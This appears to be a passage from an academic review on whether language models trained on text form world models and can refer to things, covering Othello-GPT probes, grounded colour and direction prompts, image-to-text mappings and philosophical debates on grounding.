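A person who has the board in mind can answer new questions about it, such as who is ahead. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on Othello moves prepares a network for such questions. They created 100 small tasks in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. For each task, they trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and had it label new sequences. If the network relies on the board, sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and the labels of sequences that lead to different boards should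 be unrelated. They scored the network on each of these two properties, from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

A network with the same general design as Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Without any training on Othello, the network did about as well on the first measure (0.71) and better on the second (0.84). The trained network was especially likely to treat different boards as the same when they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it generalises from the set of legal moves rather than from the board.

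Random labels are an odd test, however. A network that represents a board square by square will naturally treat two boards that differ by a disc or two as similar, and this test lowers its score for doing so. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble one another more than average.

The same paper reports the opposite result for more ordinary questions. Networks that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified whether Black or White had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those that had not. For whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, accuracy was 96.5% with that training and 85.5% without it. Training on moves evidently gave the network information about the board that it could use for other tasks, though the random-label tasks show that it doesn't treat the exact position as its basic unit.

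### Other networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained the seven kinds of network mentioned above, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on all the random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, they failed roughly 3% to 6% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language often slowed their learning.

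Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's. Even without examples of matching activations, the similarity after mapping was between 73% and 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, but the evidence is weaker than they claim. The networks they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and, on random games, still made illegal moves about a quarter to a third of the time or more, so whatever the networks shared was not an accurate board. Both networks had also learned from moves alone, so matching them with each other doesn't connect either to anything outside the game. Yuan and Søgaard's replication of legal play, however, is solid.

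Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and the same game with a scrambled vocabulary, so that the token for E6 in one might mean B2 in the other. They fitted linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions. These looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, which turns all the directions together without changing the angles between them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

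They then fitted one rotation to the activations themselves. When they ran a game in the ordinary vocabulary and applied this rotation partway through, at any layer but the last, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary. So the network's representation of the board doesn't depend on which token names which square. This result alone doesn't show that the network learned more than correlations. The two sets of games have identical statistics once the names are exchanged, so a network that had learned only statistics might also represent them alike.

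Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs flip, so the same list of moves can produce two different boards. The network used largely the same board representation for both games, and edits made with one game's probe worked nearly as well on the other. The representations differed mainly on squares where the rules were likely to disagree. A few components around the fourth and fifth layers tracked which game was in progress. Changing them shifted the network's predictions towards one set of rules or the other before any move had revealed which applied.

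In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues found that a network trained on chess records also appeared to track the board, judging by its moves. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen that found a comparable representation inside a chess-playing model.

### A game as a stand-in for the world

These experiments refute the structure claim in principle, because they show that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can form an organised model of what underlies them and use it. How far this applies to language depends on what Othello game records and ordinary text have in common.

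*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a list of Othello moves, together with the rules, determines exactly one board at each step. Text leaves a great deal out, as Bisk and colleagues argued. A network that recovers the whole board from a complete record has therefore not shown that it could recover a room from a partial description.

Othello-GPT also learned from the events themselves, whereas a language model has to learn about the world through what people chose to say about it. "E6" in an Othello record is a move, while a sentence like "the rope is on the beach" describes a state of affairs and may be false, out of date or part of a story. Because the recorded moves make up the game, the experiments bypass most of what embodiment critics care about. The record omits the texture and weight of the discs, but these don't affect the game, which could also be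 played with coins or pencil marks.

Finally, the clearest successes come from models trained on random play, which reaches strange positions as readily as sensible ones. People write with a purpose and cover a small, repetitive part of what could happen, so their text is more like championship games or taxi drivers' shortest routes. Language models train on vastly more text than the championship network had games, which may make up for some of the difference. But a model trained on 31 million purposeful routes through Manhattan still did not learn a coherent map.

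## Connecting words learned from text to things outside text

A network that tracks the state of an Othello board still has no way to pick out a real board. Similarly, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, could not pick out a coconut. Several groups have since tested how much outside help a text-trained model needs to connect words to the things they refer to.

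### Showing a model a few words

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model shown what a few words stand for can work out what others stand for. They gave GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and four versions of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion) worked examples in the prompt, without further training.

For directions, each example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose position illustrated a word such as "northeast". For colours it was an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Cut down to one example and one question each, the prompts looked like this:

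```
World:
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: northeast

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[1. 0. 0.]
Answer:
```

```
RGB: (255, 0, 0)
Answer: red

RGB: (0, 0, 128)
Answer:
```

The full direction prompts covered one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the questions were about another part. The right answer above is "southwest", which the model has to supply from what it learned in training. The colour prompts contained six basic colours and 57 others close to one of them, for example shades of red. The questions were about colours elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue.

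GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, because many web tables pair colour names with RGB codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore ran each test in three conditions. In the true condition, words had their usual meanings. In the rotated condition, they rotated the whole compass or colour space, so that "north" might label the right-hand side of the grid, "east" the bottom and "south" the left. A model that recalled the usual pairings would answer wrongly, but one that had learned how the directions relate to each other could still work out "south" from the examples. In the random condition, they shuffled the names, which removed those relations.

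| Correct answers for words not in the prompt | True | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-3, colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-2 models, directions | 10–13% | 10–14% | 5–10% |
| GPT-2 models, colours | 6–11% | 7–9% | 1–6% |

Guessing at random among the eight directions gives 13% accuracy, so the GPT-2 models were at about chance on directions. GPT-3 did as well in the rotated condition as in the true one, and much better than in the random one.

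The scores are low even though the scoring accepted partial answers, such as "green" for "dark green". When Patel and Pavlick required the exact words, GPT-3's score on directions fell to 10% in the true condition, 9% in the rotated one and 5% in the random one, all worse than blind guessing among the eight words. Its colour scores were higher, at 19%, 20% and 8%. GPT-3 also failed when the prompt showed only the four plain directions and the questions were about compounds like "northeast". The evidence therefore comes from the gap between the rotated and random conditions, and it is stronger for colour. Even GPT-3's wrong colours tended to be near misses, such as "wine" for "dark red". With examples drawn from the whole colour space instead of one region, it scored 42%, 41% and 14%.

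The rotated condition gives something to both sides of the argument about reference. GPT-3 had learned from text how colours and directions are arranged, well enough to apply the arrangement to codes with unfamiliar labels. But the same arrangement fitted the rotated world as well as the true one. A rotation *R* leaves the distance between any two points unchanged:

|*R*x − *R*y| = |x − y|

A model that has only the distances cannot determine from them which way is north. The examples in the prompt provided that information, much as one rotation was enough to map an Othello network's board onto a scrambled vocabulary. Ordinary text contains further clues, such as that north is at the top of most maps, but the model would then need to connect "top" to something outside text.

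The "world" in these experiments is also text. A 1 in the corner of a grid of zeros can represent "northeast", but it has no physical direction, and GPT-3's training text included plenty of grids and colour codes. Patel and Pavlick call the reliance on text a major limitation, since they could only test concepts that can be written faithfully as numbers.

### Feeding pictures to a language model

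In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) replaced the written codes with photographs. They took GPT-J, a text-trained model with six billion parameters, and an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. They froze both networks so that neither could learn further, then trained a single linear map between them on a large set of captioned images. GPT-J received the map's output in place of word vectors and continued the phrase "A picture of". If the two networks had represented the world in unrelated ways, a linear map should have had little success.

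The researchers compared image encoders whose training had used different amounts of language. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions. NF-ResNet had learned to sort pictures into named categories. BEIT had learned from pictures alone, by filling in hidden parts. On 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the generated caption contained the right name 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with an encoder that had random weights.

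BEIT matters most here because language had already shaped the other two encoders before they were connected to GPT-J. Its 13% is poor but far above 0.4%, and its mistakes were sensible. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in the mistakes made with CLIP. So GPT-J received something like "small, furry, lives in woodland" and produced "rabbit" for a squirrel. Merullo and colleagues also found that BEIT's vectors separated kinds of animal less well than the other encoders' vectors, so the mistakes came at least partly from BEIT itself. Its caption scores more than doubled after it was trained further to classify images.

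Captions can overstate how much a system like this detects in a picture, because a model that has recognised a beach may add a sandcastle just because the two often appear together in text. Questions about pictures were harder. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 37% of them correctly without a picture, 40% with pictures encoded by CLIP, and only 32% with pictures encoded by BEIT.

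Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared the two kinds of network directly, without generating any text. They used 14 vision models and 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 concepts they averaged a vision model's vectors over at least 100 pictures, and averaged a language model's vectors for the word over sentences from Wikipedia. With the picture vectors in a matrix **A** and the word vectors in **B**, they looked for the matrix **R** that minimises

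‖**RA** − **B**‖, where **R**ᵀ**R** = **I**

The condition on **R** lets it rotate or reflect the picture vectors but not stretch them, so it cannot make two differently shaped arrangements match. They fitted **R** on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For each test concept, they checked whether the right word was among the 100 nearest to the rotated picture vector, out of 79,059 candidates.

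In the best pairing of a vision model with a language model, the correct word was among the 100 nearest for 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for guessing and 0.6% for a comparison that used only word length and frequency. Larger language models matched better. The best vision model was trained on images labelled by category, but one trained on pictures alone still reached about 55%. Words with one meaning did much better than words with four or more (57% against 25%), as expected if averaging over sentences blurs meanings together. The correct word came first only about one time in 20, and a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class such as vehicles. As with the squirrels and rabbits, the match between pictures and text is real but coarse.

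Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model must be alike because both model the world, the only thing their training data have in common. This overlooks the people who took and sorted the photographs. The picture vector for "squirrel" is an average over images that somebody had already labelled "squirrel", so people had used language to group the pictures before the comparison began.

### How many examples it takes

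Bender and Koller anticipated such experiments. In another version of their thought experiment, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li and colleagues reply that the argument fails if one can line up the words and the pictures with little or no help. As few as 297 matched pairs gave them a map that did far better than chance, but every method they tried without matched pairs failed.

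Others have had some success without pairs on a small scale. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review work by Schnaus and colleagues, whose program looks for the assignment of names to groups of pictures that best matches the distances among the pictures to the distances among the words. On a standard set of images in ten categories of animals and vehicles, it classified 51.1% correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

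This is consistent with the rotated compass example, because a compass is a special case. It looks the same after a quarter turn, so its internal relations cannot fix which way is north. The similarities among ten kinds of animal and vehicle have no such symmetry. Cats are close to dogs and far from trucks, and frogs are somewhat distant from the others, so one assignment of names fits better than the rest. When the structure is asymmetric enough, relations learned from text can partly determine what words refer to.

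Knowing a few words also makes new ones easier to learn. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning in which a program has to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing each with known words. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known words and about 90% with 83, where chance is 50%.

But researchers supplied the pictures in all of these studies. Bender and Koller's octopus would still need to be shown something before it could pick out a coconut, although it would need far fewer lessons than their story suggests.

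### Whether a text-trained model can refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that language models can refer to things in the world, but they reject the argument from matching structure. Some mapping exists between almost any two sets of objects, so a mapping alone cannot be what makes a word about its object. They also deny that sensory data would be enough. In their thought experiment, millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have ample sensory data, but like a language model it would only be predicting the next item in records of other people's dealings with the world.

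The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) bases its own account on philosophical theories of what makes an inner state, in a brain or a machine, about something. It sets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but no history of selection gave it that function, so it can't be mistaken. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions, because they respond to edges and evolution kept them for doing so. If one responds when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

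On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium. They can still talk about uranium because they learned the word from others, who often learned it from others themselves. A language model also picks up the word from people who already use it.

The second condition is harder to meet. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true, so a model can do well by continuing a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If an internal state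 survives this training because it helps produce true statements about uranium, then its function concerns uranium, and a false answer is a failure because it misdescribes uranium.

Bender and Koller's claim was about learning from text alone, and human feedback on whether an answer is true brings in something from outside the text. One can therefore accept every step of this argument and still hold their claim about reference for a model that has only predicted words.

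Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for such a model. In 2023 they suggested that a prompt like Patel and Pavlick's might supply a temporary standard of success, since it makes an answer about a colour code right or wrong. In a recent post on the published paper, they use the example of board games, where a network tracks the board because doing so helps it predict legal moves. This argument works well for Othello, where an error about the board leads to wrong predictions. It applies less easily to ordinary text, where predicting what people write often means tracking what they believe, as in the pamphlet example.

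Critics reply that any connection a model has to the world belongs to people rather than to the model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that theories based on selection became credible because of animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and their link to the world runs through human raters. If a false answer convinces the raters, the model is still rewarded, whereas an animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten whatever anyone thinks.

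That objection is weaker when no rater is involved. Developers also train models by running the code the models write and rewarding programs that pass the tests. This gives a model feedback from running code, which Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. But neither kind of system has learned from text alone.

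Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. They describe two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world: the person either consults human writing and interprets it, or prompts a model and interprets its output. In their framework, only people experience the world directly, and a person supplies the interpretation on both routes. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They add that even if some of the model's internal states do track Paris, this depends on the work of writers who had already connected the word to the city.

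The diagram can't establish this by itself, since Floridi and colleagues chose its arrows. People also borrow reference all the time. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly, because the community contains experts who can. Floridi and colleagues can answer that this speaker has seen other trees, and can be asked to give reasons and held to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world.

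The remaining dispute is whether a speaker can take every word from other speakers and still use any of them to refer to things. More experiments on what models write are unlikely to settle this. Cojocariu accepts this, holding that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of words.

### What language conveys about the senses

A person can refer to uranium without knowing what it looks like, so the claim about experience needs separate evidence. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on different features. The models matched people's ratings most closely on non-sensory features, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on features related to bodily movement. Models trained on both images and text came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

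This is the order Bisk and colleagues would have predicted, and it is some of the better evidence for their view. But ratings have the same weakness as a written exam, so even a perfect match for "rose" would not show whether a model knew how a rose smells.

People who have been blind from birth learn about colour almost entirely from what others say. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups disagreed mainly about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had simply remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they inferred what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

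A 2021 follow-up by Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups agreed that two bananas probably share a colour while two cars may well differ, and they gave similar explanations.

Xie and Alanwar describe a text-trained model in much the same terms. They argue that text contains words and the relations among them, and that the reader has to supply what a word brings to mind. A model without senses has to infer that content from neighbouring words. The content also varies among people. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found, among 100 people, between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts behind a common noun such as "penguin".

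The comparison with blind people works best for colour. Touch may explain some of the agreement about animals, but no other sense reveals colour, so what blind people know about it is a fair guide to what language can teach. They know much of its structure and the reasons behind it, but have some surprising gaps in their knowledge of the facts. The comparison also limits what Patel and Pavlick's colour test can show about experience, because a person blind from birth could learn to name RGB codes from the same examples, in the rotated world as well as the true one.
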